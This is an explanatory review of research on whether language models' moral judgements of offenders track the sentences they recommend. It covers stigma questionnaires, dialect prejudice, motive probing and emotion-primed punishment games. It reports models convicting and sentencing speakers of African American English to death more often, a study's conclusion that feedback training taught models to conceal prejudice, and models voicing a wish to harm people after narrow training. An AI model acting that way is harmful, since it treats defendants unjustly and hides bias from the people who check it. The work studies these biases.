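# Language models' moral judgements of offenders and the punishments they recommend

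## What it means for judgement and punishment to be coupled

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge a person who has committed a crime, including how dangerous he is, how much he is to blame, and whether others should avoid him. They can also recommend a punishment. Researchers have mostly studied these judgements and recommendations separately, and few have measured whether a model's judgement of an offender is related to the punishment it recommends.

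Suppose a researcher writes two versions of a case about the same burglary. In both, a 34-year-old man forces the back door of an empty house at night and leaves with a laptop and some jewellery. In the first version, he works in a warehouse and his neighbours call him quiet and helpful. In the second, he has no steady work, and his neighbours call him volatile and avoid him. The researcher gives each version to a model and asks how dangerous the man is, from 1 to 10, and then how many years in prison he should serve. If the danger rating rises from 3 in the first version to 7 in the second, the recommended sentence might also rise, or it might stay the same.

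A *vignette* is a short written scenario in which the researcher varies chosen details and keeps the rest the same. The model's *moral evaluation* is its stated judgement of the offender. One form this can take is a rating of *dangerousness*, which is how likely the offender is to harm others in future. The *recommended penalty* is the punishment the model proposes, in years, money or points on a scale. *Coupling* is the degree to which the moral evaluation and the recommended penalty change together. *Offence severity* is distinct from all of these and means how serious the act is, regardless of who did it.

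The order and setting of the questions matter. If a researcher asks for the judgement and the punishment in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces the second, and the two may agree for that reason alone. Asking in separate conversations avoids this.

### Measuring the link

The usual measure of coupling is the correlation coefficient, *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, two models might assess four burglars who committed the same burglary but are described differently. The models agree on how dangerous each burglar is but recommend different sentences.

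| Burglar | Danger rating (both models) | Model A, years | Model B, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

For both models, the average rating is 5 and the average sentence is 2 years. Subtracting 5 from each burglar's rating and 2 from his sentence, then multiplying the two differences, gives four products that add up to 6 for Model A and 2 for Model B. Dividing each total by the square root of (sum of squared rating differences × sum of squared sentence differences), here √(20 × 2), or about 6.3, puts it on a fixed scale. The result is *r* = 0.95 for Model A and *r* = 0.32 for Model B. The models recommend the same average sentence, but only Model A's sentences follow its ratings closely.

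Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about their values, then recorded which values the models favoured when giving advice on 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The correlation between professed and enacted values was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for a group of 55 people. The study did not concern offenders, but it suggests that a weak link between what respondents profess and what they choose is ordinary in people too.

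A correlation does not measure the size of the effect. If Model A had recommended 10, 20, 20 and 30 years, *r* would still be 0.95, although each extra point of danger would add three years to a burglar's sentence instead of less than four months. A study of coupling therefore needs to report both how regularly the penalty changes with the evaluation and by how much.

### Grounds for a penalty: desert, prevention and stigma

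Some connection between judgement and punishment is part of punishment itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), legal punishment deliberately imposes a burden and also expresses condemnation, which distinguishes a prison sentence from a parking ticket. How much the judgement should affect the length of the sentence depends on the reason for punishing.

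Retributivists hold that offenders should be punished because they deserve it, and in proportion to what they deserve. Desert depends on the past act and the offender's blame for it. On this view the two burglars should get the same sentence, because the neighbours' opinion doesn't affect how culpable either man was when he forced the door. A threat against one burglar's family, however, would affect how culpable he was.

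Consequentialists justify punishment by its benefits, chiefly the crime it may prevent by deterring, confining or reforming people. If the volatile man really is more likely to break into another house or hurt someone, that is a reason to hold him longer. A familiar objection is that this reasoning allows excessive sentences if they work. More recently, the philosopher Antony Duff has objected that such a system treats offenders as dangerous outsiders instead of fellow citizens who broke the rules. Mixed theories try to keep the benefits while meeting the first objection. In the best-known mixed theory, H. L. A. Hart's, the general aim of punishment is prevention, but principles of justice forbid punishing the innocent or punishing the guilty too harshly. A model that reasoned this way might recommend harsher sentences for more dangerous offenders only up to some ceiling, so a single correlation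 would describe it badly.

Someone can also condemn an offender severely and recommend very little punishment. Critics of the view that punishment exists to communicate censure make this point when they ask why a formal conviction, or a denunciation by the judge, could not express that censure without prison. A harsh judgement paired with a mild penalty therefore does not prove that a person or a model is confused.

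Stigma is a negative mark attached to a person or group, and researchers measure it with questions such as whether one would work with the person or live next door. It doesn't justify a penalty, because people's unwillingness to live next to a man doesn't show that he was more to blame or that he will offend again. But stigma can affect a sentence when it is presented as a prediction. In the Texas murder case that became *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a jury could impose death only if it found that the defendant was likely to commit violence in future. According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the defence's own psychologist testified that Duane Buck probably would not, but also gave evidence that Buck was statistically more likely to act violently because he is black. The Supreme Court found that Buck's lawyer had failed him by introducing this evidence. The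 New York Times quoted Chief Justice Roberts as writing, "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." The ruling did not remove dangerousness from sentencing, since the Texas statute required a prediction; the fault was in basing that prediction on race. A model's danger rating calls for the same caution, because it may reflect a real sign of risk or only the stigma attached to a group.

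### What people do

In people, moral judgement and punishment are linked, though the nature of the link is disputed. Kruis, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Dangerousness Mediates Punitive Attitudes Toward Sex Offenders*, gave 1,093 people a vignette about someone convicted of a sexual offence and asked them to recommend a sentence as if they were jurors. The vignettes varied the sex and age of both the perpetrator and the victim. Participants recommended longer sentences and higher fines, and gave more support to sanctions after release, when the offender was male or older and when the victim was a younger adolescent.

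The researchers then tested an explanation from attribution theory, which holds that people punish according to the character and causes they read into an act. They used path analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the routes it might take, to test whether the details of the case lengthened sentences by making the offender seem more dangerous. Perceived dangerousness explained part of the effect on sentence length, but not all of it. That makes sense for the victim's age at least, since many people would call an offence against a younger child worse in itself. *Examining Sex- and Sexuality-Based Bias in Punitive Attitudes Toward Offenders* (2024), a companion experiment with 841 people, found a similar pattern for aggravated assault and domestic abuse. Participants gave harsher penalties to male offenders and to those who had attacked women, and stigmatising perceptions,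 including dangerousness, blame and social distance, explained part of the difference.

Both designs have the same weakness. The experimenters controlled the details of the case, but participants supplied the danger ratings. Someone who already wanted a long sentence could have rated the offender as dangerous to match.

*Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) reports two older experiments that varied the risk of reoffending directly, along with the moral seriousness of the act. Participants gave harsher sentences for more serious acts, but the likelihood of reoffending made no difference, except in one unusual case where a brain tumour had caused the violence and participants wanted to confine the man to prevent further harm. Together with the work of Kruis and colleagues, this suggests that people's danger ratings can correlate with their sentences even when a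 stated risk of reoffending would not change those sentences. The studies used different offences, so their results may conflict less than they seem to. But an experiment that only correlates two ratings from a language model likewise cannot show whether changing one judgement would change the other.

Gray and Wegner's *Moral Typecasting* (2009) distinguished moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, from moral patiency, the capacity to have right or wrong done to one. Over seven studies, they found that people who see much of one in somebody tend to see less of the other. Andrea Miller and Eugene Borgida applied this idea to sentencing in *Moral typecasting underlies punitive responses to crime* (2016). Their participants first read about two people, one clearly a criminal and the other clearly a victim, and then read a second story in which the same two people behaved identically,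 for instance by committing a crime together. Palo Alto University's *Moral Typecasting May Play A Large Role in How People Perceive Offenders* reports that participants still saw more moral agency in the former offender, held him more responsible for the joint crime and recommended a more severe sentence for him. Perceived agency predicted the sentences. The pattern held even when the offender had committed the earlier crime to help somebody, so Miller and Borgida concluded that agency is separate from desert or bad character.

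*Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* found the reverse about agency in six studies, where participants saw less agency in people who did harm than in neutral or kind people. The typecasting account is therefore unsettled. Miller and Borgida's method may be more useful than their theory for studying models, because it keeps the present act identical and changes only what the reader already thinks of the person.

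### Value formation and rule reporting

If a model's penalties follow its evaluations, the reason must lie in its training, which has two main stages. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that during pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles and forum threads. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual two steps: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to respond to instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

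The *value formation* hypothesis is that training gave the model a general evaluative disposition, which works like an attitude and shapes several kinds of answer, including answers to new questions. The *rule reporting* hypothesis is that the model repeats what laws, courts or texts usually say, without such a disposition shaping its answers. Under rule reporting, a model could have learned from newspapers that people call burglars with a violent reputation dangerous, and from court reports that such burglars get longer sentences, without anything connecting the two.

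Marks and his co-authors give a reason to take value formation seriously. They argue that post-training refines a character, the Assistant, with its own traits and preferences, and that training on one narrow behaviour can change that character broadly. They cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure computer code later expressed a wish to harm people, though they are unsure how complete their account is. *Value Drifts* (2025) offers narrower evidence. It found that a small Llama 3 model acquired its stances on topics such as abortion mainly during supervised fine-tuning, and that later training on human preferences barely changed them. Training can evidently instil a stance, but it is unclear whether a stance on one subject affects the sentence a model recommends for a burglar.

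The nearest established distinction is between moral performance and moral competence. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on tests of moral reasoning, told the UAB Reporter (2026) that performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, the "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Value formation requires less than competence. A model would have formed a value, though a bad one, if a general dislike of unemployed men led it to lengthen every sentence it gave them.

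Three views of the link between judgement and penalty follow.

- One attitude towards the person produces both answers.
- The model reports learned rules and typical sentences, and its two answers agree because the texts behind them agree.
- The model does judge the person but keeps that judgement out of the consequence.

Models can separate a judgement from what they do next, which makes the last view less odd than it may sound. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models which of several options was right and, in a separate call, had them choose as the person in the situation. One small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, chose the option it had judged wrong in about one scenario in five. The gap depended on post-training. Of two assistants built on the same Llama 3.1 base model, Meta's showed the gap, while Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, showed none that the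 test could detect. The scenarios concerned the model's own conduct and involved no sentencing, so they show only that such a separation can occur. Hosseini and colleagues found a "judgment-consequence gap" when models allocated clinical care, a task closer to sentencing.

A high correlation cannot distinguish among these views. Suppose a model rates a typical shoplifter 2 for danger, a typical burglar 5 and a typical killer 9, and recommends half a year, 3 years and 20 years. The correlation is 0.95, the same as Model A's. Yet a table listing a usual danger rating and a usual sentence for each offence would produce exactly these numbers, and would give identical answers for the quiet burglar and the volatile one. A model that judged people harshly but kept that judgement out of its sentences could also produce them, because the gravity of the offence would raise both figures anyway. Models'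 ratings can also correlate for no good reason, as *Value Entanglement* (2026) found for moral and economic value. A low correlation doesn't settle much either, because a model that based its sentences strictly on desert would have a principled reason to ignore dangerousness.

A better test of coupling is whether the recommended punishment still varies with the moral judgement when the offence is held constant, either by design, as with the two burglars, or statistically, with methods such as partial correlation and mediation analysis. Even if it does, the model might have learned a rule that certain kinds of people get longer sentences. To distinguish such a rule from an attitude towards the offender, researchers have to test unfamiliar cases, or examine the model's internal activations and alter them to see whether the judgement and the punishment both change.

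## How models rate offenders and other stigmatised people

To compare a model's judgement of an offender with the sentence it recommends, researchers must first measure the judgement, and the result can depend on the method. For example, a model may rate a burglar as low in danger but describe him as unpredictable in the notes it writes before answering. Most research on such differences concerns people with mental illnesses and speakers of stigmatised dialects, with much less on people accused or convicted of crimes.

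### Ways to elicit a judgement

The simplest method is a rating scale. The researcher presents a vignette and asks for a number or a choice from a list. Some questions measure *social distance*, which is how close a relationship the respondent would accept with the person described. The US National Stigma Studies, part of a long-running survey of American adults, include questions about danger and social distance that researchers have since asked language models. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full wording. The examples below are slightly shortened.

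| What it measures | Sample question | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerousness | How likely is the person to do something violent toward other people? | Not at all likely to very likely |
| Social distance | How willing would you be to have the person live next door? | Definitely unwilling to definitely willing |
| Social distance | How willing would you be to have the person marry into the family? | Definitely unwilling to definitely willing |
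| Blame | How likely is it that the person's own bad character caused the situation? | Not at all likely to very likely |

For the danger and social-distance questions, Sankar and colleagues count an answer as stigmatising if it falls in the less accepting half of the scale. They count "Do not know" as not stigmatising, so a model that gave that answer to every question would get a perfect score.

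The 27-item Attribution Questionnaire (AQ-27), developed by the psychologist Patrick Corrigan and his colleagues, is more relevant to punishment. It concerns Harry, a man with schizophrenia, and people answer on a nine-point scale. Some items cover how dangerous Harry is, how frightened the respondent would feel near him, and how much he is to blame for his condition. Others cover whether doctors should treat him against his will and whether he belongs in a psychiatric hospital, away from his neighbours. The questionnaire therefore measures both how people judge Harry and how much they support coercing him. A researcher could adapt it to offenders by replacing Harry with a burglar and the hospital with a prison.

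A researcher can let the model describe the person in its own words instead of choosing from fixed answers, then have a human or another model score the description. Unlike a rating, this shows which judgements the model makes when the question hasn't already suggested them.

Researchers can also tell a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and score that text too. This gives them a second sample of what the model writes about the person, less constrained than a multiple-choice answer. The text is not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer, because in earlier experiments models gave reasons that did not match what had changed their answers.

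### Stigma in answers and in reasoning

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, examined whether language models could safely replace therapists, who should not stigmatise their clients. They used vignettes from the national stigma survey, each describing someone with symptoms of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or, as a control, someone with ordinary worries. They varied the person's gender, race and education to produce 72 vignettes, and asked the models 14 questions about each, putting every question separately. They also gave the models a summary of good therapeutic practice, including an instruction not to stigmatise, which should have made harsh answers less likely.

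OpenAI's GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and Llama 3.1-405B, the largest of the four Meta models tested, did so 75% of the time. No model gave a stigmatising answer about the person with ordinary worries. Every model always answered that it would be unwilling to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. Llama 3.1-405B almost always rated the person with schizophrenia as likely to be violent towards others, although the vignette describes someone who hears voices, stays in his room and has hurt nobody. Larger models did not reliably give fewer stigmatising answers, and Llama 3.1-405B did worse overall than the 70-billion-parameter version.

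Models' answers about the same person sometimes varied with the question. GPT-4o was willing to be friends with someone dependent on alcohol, but not to work closely with him, live next door to him or spend an evening with him. In a study of offenders, the strength of the link between a model's answers and the sentences it recommends could therefore depend on whether the questions were about neighbours or friends. Moore and colleagues also caution that answers to such questions may not correlate with a model's behaviour elsewhere, and recommending a sentence is one such behaviour.

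Sankar and colleagues, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, extended this experiment to eight models from Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and added vignettes about bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. The models had to reason step by step in a scratchpad, choose an answer and write a short justification. Two clinical psychologists drew up categories of stigmatising statement, such as assumptions of violence or incompetence, and a severity scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then used these to tag all the reasoning. Clinicians who checked 100 examples agreed with about 95% of its tags and found that it had caught about 92% of the statements they considered stigmatising.

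For all eight models, the reasoning revealed more stigma than the answers. One model answered that it would be willing to have Mary, a woman with symptoms of depression, marry into the family. Its reason was that her condition was treatable, which implies that someone with an untreatable condition might deserve rejection. The models assumed people were dangerous mostly when they had schizophrenia or alcohol dependence. One model concluded that it would be unsafe to work with a man with schizophrenia, though nothing in the vignette suggested that he had threatened or harmed anyone. Asking for reasoning first also made the final answers less stigmatising, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would have thought the problem had shrunk.

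The gap between the models' reasoning and their answers may be smaller than these results suggest, partly because the researchers defined stigma broadly. They counted the statement that a man "shows signs of an eating disorder" as stigma, although they had written the vignette to describe one. Most of the stigma they found towards the person with everyday worries came from statements that treated ordinary behaviour as a symptom, which are not hostile in the way that assuming someone is violent is. When Sankar and colleagues counted only statements of at least moderate severity, the Llama models' reasoning was about as stigmatising as their answers, though the gap remained for most other models. Claude Opus 4.5 also graded its own reasoning as well as that of the other models. It received 18 stigma tags for the person with everyday worries, while the other models in the main comparison received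 between 40 and 58.

The two studies give researchers a method for studying offenders and a reason not to take a mild answer at face value, but their percentages do not carry over to offenders. The people in the vignettes have done nothing wrong, so assuming that they are violent is a prejudice about illness, whereas an offender's record can be real evidence about what he will do. If a model predicts that a man with four convictions for assault will hit someone again, the prediction may be reasonable, but the scoring rule above would still count it as stigmatising.

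Findings about blame for illness apply even less well to offenders. Sankar and colleagues had a category for the belief that illness reflects weakness or bad character, and no model's reasoning was tagged with it. But a burglar is responsible for the burglary in a way that someone with depression is not responsible for being ill. A model that never blames people for being ill could still blame offenders heavily, or blame some of them more than others for the same act.

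### Defendants and people with convictions

Employers are often reluctant to hire people with criminal records, and a model could learn the same reluctance from the texts it trains on. Few researchers have checked by putting the stigma questions above to models about people with convictions. A suitable design does exist. Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, tested whether the features of a stigma affect how biased a model's output is. They used six features from psychology:

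- aesthetics, or how far the mark puts others off
- concealability, or whether the person can hide it
- course, or how it changes over time
- disruptiveness, or how much it strains dealings with others
- origin, or how it came about, including whether the person is responsible
- peril, or how dangerous it seems

Both people and models rated the stigmas on these features. Peril is close to dangerousness, and origin is close to blame. A researcher could have a model rate burglars and fraudsters for peril and origin, then test which rating better predicts the sentences it recommends. If peril predicted them and origin did not, the sentences would seem aimed more at preventing crime than at giving offenders what they deserve.

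*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) shows a practical difficulty in questioning models about defendants. The researchers asked GPT-4o and other models to judge whether defendants would reoffend. In one answer, the model declined to consider race, gender or age, then noted that assessments of reoffending often take account of earlier convictions, though these do not guarantee future crime. Other answers began like refusals but ended with a decision. These "soft refusals", as the researchers call them, were common. Some mentioned a protected characteristic, such as that the defendant was a black man, without making clear whether it had affected the decision.

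How a researcher handles such answers could change the result of a study of coupling. If a model refuses to rate the most frightening offenders but sentences all of them, dropping the refusals would remove the high end of the danger scale, and the remaining ratings and sentences might appear almost unrelated. Counting soft refusals as refusals would discard decisions the model made.

### Trust and motive

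A model can distrust someone for reasons other than dangerousness. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* describes a study in which Yaniv Dover and Valeria Lerman compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by models with the responses of about a thousand people. They tested whether a model's trust in someone depends on that person's competence, benevolence and integrity, which researchers usually treat as the three components of trustworthiness. They concluded that the models form something resembling trust, though it works somewhat differently from human trust.

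The people in these simulations were not offenders, but rating the three qualities separately would also be useful for studying offenders. A burglary is strong evidence about a man's integrity but almost no evidence about how well he drives a forklift. If a model lowered both ratings after learning of the burglary, it would seem to have formed a generally negative view of him. If it lowered only the integrity rating, that would suggest a narrower judgement, and a researcher could then check which of the ratings the model's recommended sentence followed.

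Blame also depends on motive. Most people would judge a man who robbed a neighbour out of spite more harshly than one who needed money for medicine. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) studied how models infer motives when a story doesn't state them. In one story, a physician called Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment he never gave. Depending on the version, Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. The model then rates, on a scale from 1 to 6, statements that he acted out of duty, concern for others, self-interest or intent to harm.

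The instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 12B judged Bauer more favourably than people who read the same story did when he reported the fraud. It rated his concern for others about a point higher and his self-interest about a point lower. It also rated his intent to harm between half a point and a point lower, whatever he did. Four much stronger Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.1, showed broadly the same pattern, as did five older models. But when Bauer kept silent, Gemma rated him lower than people did on every motive, including duty and concern for others.

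A low malice rating could mean that the model detects no malice, or that it detects some and has learned not to mention it. To find out, Wu and Shi used *linear probes*, simple statistical classifiers that read a particular piece of information from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained a probe for each motive on short texts that stated why somebody had acted. They then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one. These are the results when Bauer reports to the clinic:

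| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and intent to harm, the model's ratings did not differ from its internal readings by more than chance would explain. It rated intent to harm low because its internal reading was low, at least along the directions that the probes measured. For duty and concern for others, its ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma even rated Bauer's duty higher than that of people whom the texts described as having acted from duty.

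Gemma could recognise malice when it was given a motive. In a separate test, the model explained in its own words why an insurance employee had reported his colleagues or kept quiet. It mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass them in at most 1% of its answers, while people did so in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence about moving an armchair, the figure was 7% or less.

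An offence may have the same effect as the grudge, because it also gives a model a reason to judge the person harshly. The models' leniency towards a whistleblower might therefore not extend to a burglar. It might remain when it is clear what the person did but not why, as with a shove that could have been an accident. A model that assumes the kinder motive would rate the offender as less culpable than a human judge would, and might recommend a lower sentence even though it withheld no judgement.

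Wu and Shi also altered the model's activations directly, a technique called *steering*. Adding the direction for intent to harm raised the model's ratings of that motive to the human level. It also raised ratings of self-interest, as one would expect if a general unfavourable impression influenced both ratings. But it raised ratings of concern for others too, which such an impression should have lowered, so the result only partly supports the idea of a single attitude.

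Whether post-training caused the charitable pattern remains unclear. Wu and Shi planned to compare the instruction-tuned Gemma, which had been through post-training, with its pre-trained version, but the comparison was uninformative because the pre-trained model barely used the rating scale. Its ratings for texts that stated a motive and texts that stated an opposing one differed by only about half a point, compared with more than two points for the instruction-tuned model. The probes found no more intent to harm in the pre-trained model than in the instruction-tuned one, which is weak evidence against the idea that post-training had hidden an earlier, more suspicious view of the whistleblower.

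### Unstated evaluation and dialect

Models can also treat people differently without stating any judgement of them. The best-known evidence comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). The researchers adapted the *matched guise* technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects or languages, and gave models tweets in African American English and standard American English. In one set, the tweets formed pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another "I am so happy".

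A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Hofmann and colleagues placed each tweet in an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it, then compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". This comparison can reveal an association even if the model would never write the insulting word. When the prompts gave only the dialect and did not mention race, the words that GPT-4 associated most strongly with speakers of African American English included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When the prompts named African Americans, the strongest associations were words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious".

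The researchers then gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. When the charge was an unspecified crime, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models had to choose between life and death, they chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard American English. Every model family convicted speakers of African American English more often, and all but one sentenced them to death more often. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a model's predictions unpredictably, so the researchers used several prompts and compared the results.

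These results are dated, since the newest model tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4, but they still show why a study of the link between judgement and punishment cannot rely on stated judgements alone. Suppose a model gives two burglars the same danger rating of 4 but recommends a longer sentence for the one whose statement to the police is in African American English. The ratings would explain none of the difference, so a researcher might conclude that judgement and punishment are unconnected, even though an unstated impression of the speaker could have lengthened the sentence. However, Hofmann and colleagues compared whole dialects, so their trial results do not show whether the individual speakers whom a model associated with the worst words also received the harshest penalties.

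Training with human feedback seemed to improve only the stated attitudes. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words that models openly associated with African Americans rose from −0.2 for GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, to 1.0 for GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The average for words associated with the dialect was about −1 in both models. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the model to conceal its prejudice. A simpler explanation is that the people giving feedback corrected the open insults they saw and did not encounter the associations with dialect.

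Later models show a similar bias, though the contrast between stated and unstated attitudes is less clear. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The models rated the tweets in African American English as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The difference grew when the models saw both tweets in a pair together. In sentencing experiments, a researcher who shows a model two offenders at once may therefore get a larger gap than one who presents them separately.

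Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas openly mentioning African Americans in the 2024 experiments had produced kinder language. This may be because Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about the content of a tweet, while the earlier researchers named a group of people and asked about its members. A model may have learned to describe African Americans favourably without learning to describe their dialect favourably. Positive language can also convey stereotypes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' writing still contained stereotyped ideas about African Americans' upbringings but expressed them in very positive terms.

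Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured word probabilities in ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their prompts asked about a speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate, much as the social-distance questions do. Negative words were roughly 17% more probable after a sentence in African American English than after the same sentence in standard English. In the neighbour prompts, "shady" was 74% more probable.

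The overall effect was small, and only modestly larger than the differences the researchers found when they varied a trivial detail instead of dialect, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Some opposite descriptions also both became more probable after African American English, such as "dirty" and "clean" for a roommate, which no consistent stereotype would produce. Abdullah and Orji found that the models were much worse at predicting text in this dialect, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the result. Neither they nor Kondapally and colleagues asked the models for a verdict or a sentence, and it remains unknown whether the strongest current models would still punish the two groups of speakers differently.

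## The view that one attitude produces both answers

On the one-attitude view, a language model that reads about the burglar whose neighbours call him volatile forms an unfavourable evaluation of him, and this raises both its danger rating and its recommended sentence. People can react similarly. Someone who learns that his neighbour has been stealing from old people may come to think badly of the neighbour altogether, and will then probably call him dangerous, stop greeting him and want him to spend longer in prison. The view requires the model to have an internal state with the same effects that condemnation has in people, but it does not require the model to feel anything.

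The way models learn gives some reason to expect such a state. During pre-training they predict text written by people, and a writer who despises someone is likely to insult him and then demand a harsh punishment. A model that kept track of the writer's disapproval could use it to predict both the insult and the demand, which might be easier to learn than a separate rule for each. An attitude would also help a model answer new questions. For example, a model that disapproved of someone for sabotaging a rival's pumpkin before a village show could propose a penalty even though courts have no usual sentence for it.

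The main prediction is that if a researcher changes the evaluation but not the facts, the penalty will change too. If the model were only reporting the usual sentence for burglary, the burglar's sentence would stay the same.

Researchers cannot directly set a model's opinion of an offender, so they have used emotion as a substitute, either by asking a model to report its emotion before it decides or by inducing one. The substitute is reasonable because anger at a wrongdoer makes people more willing to punish him, but it is imperfect because a person can be in a bad mood without condemning anyone.

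### Asking for an emotion before the decision

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a game in which an uninvolved observer can pay to punish a selfish player. Player 1 and Player 2 have earned 30 points together, and Player 1 either divides them evenly or keeps between 16 and 20. Player 2 has to accept. The observer has 10 points and can reduce Player 1's earnings to zero at a price that varies by round from 0 to 9 points. The observer gains nothing by punishing. Each observer played 60 rounds, one for every combination of split and price, with new players each time. Human observers exchanged their points for small sums of money, whereas for the models the price was only a number in the prompt.

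The observers were 1,017 adults and four models: GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Each model played the game 1,017 times, once in the role of each human participant. The prompt gave that person's age, gender and scores on questionnaires about traits such as depression and sensitivity to injustice.

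The observer rated its emotion after seeing the split and again after deciding. Each rating used two numbers from −100 to 100, one for *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and one for *arousal* (how intense it is). Liu and colleagues asked for numbers to give the models less opportunity to repeat familiar phrases about anger.

After unfair splits, the models' valence ratings were 19 to 48 points lower than people's. The models also punished more often, in 68% to 86% of rounds compared with 35% for people. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models responded less to the price, and their punishment rate jumped between an even split and a split of 16 to 14, then stayed high. A model following the rule "punish any uneven split" would punish in 50 of the 60 rounds, or 83%. DeepSeek-V3 punished in 82%, and without the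 personal descriptions, both DeepSeek models punished in 83%. A rule about fairness could therefore account for most of these models' decisions, without any attitude towards Player 1.

Among unfair splits, observers who reported more unpleasant emotion still punished more after adjustment for the price. This link was much stronger in three of the models than in people. In a mediation analysis, reported emotion accounted for part of the effect of unfairness on punishment, in people and in all four models. But the personal descriptions in the prompts may have contributed to these correlations. If a prompt describes someone as highly sensitive to injustice, a model playing that person may report a worse emotion and punish more often even if the emotion doesn't affect the punishment.

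Liu and colleagues also trained a machine-learning classifier to predict each decision from the unfairness, the price and the two emotion ratings, then estimated how much each contributed to the predictions. Valence contributed 43% for o3-mini and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 21% for people, for whom unfairness and price contributed more. These figures describe what predicts a decision, which may differ from what causes it.

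To test for a causal effect, the researchers had the models play the same 60 rounds with no mention of emotion. They also had 76 people play five rounds without reporting their emotions, ten rounds with reports and five more without. Asking for the report roughly doubled the odds of punishing (regression coefficient B = 0.67 on the log-odds scale, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.95). Someone who punished in half the rounds without the report would punish in about two-thirds of them with it.

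The regression used people as its reference group, so 0.67 is the estimate for people. For each model, the study gives the difference between the model's effect and the human one. Adding that difference to 0.67 gives the model's effect.

| Observer | Correlation between valence and punishing | Effect of asking for the emotion (B) | Odds of punishing multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.19 | 0.67 | 2 |
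| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 5.13 | 170 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 2.38 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 1.70 | 5 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 0.72 | 2 |

Asking this way made every model more punitive. *Prompted to Feel, Primed to Punish*, an earlier version of the paper, reported the increase for the two reasoning models and presented the experiment on people as a replication.

The question had by far the largest effect on GPT-3.5, which had the weakest correlation between emotions and punishments, and the smallest effect on o3-mini, which had the strongest. If the question worked by bringing an existing attitude into the decision, the reverse might be expected. A defender of the one-attitude view could reply that o3-mini's attitude was already influencing its decisions, so the question added little. With only four models, the pattern could also be chance.

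### The arithmetic control

The emotion question might have increased punishment for reasons unrelated to emotion, since it also gave people an extra task, made them pause, and had them click on a grid. To test this, Liu and colleagues had another 66 people do arithmetic instead. After seeing the split, they solved two sums, such as 10 + 40 and 15 + 35, and clicked the point on the same grid that matched their answers. They punished about as often as they had before the sums began. People who reported their emotions punished slightly more than those who did the sums (0.19 standard deviations).

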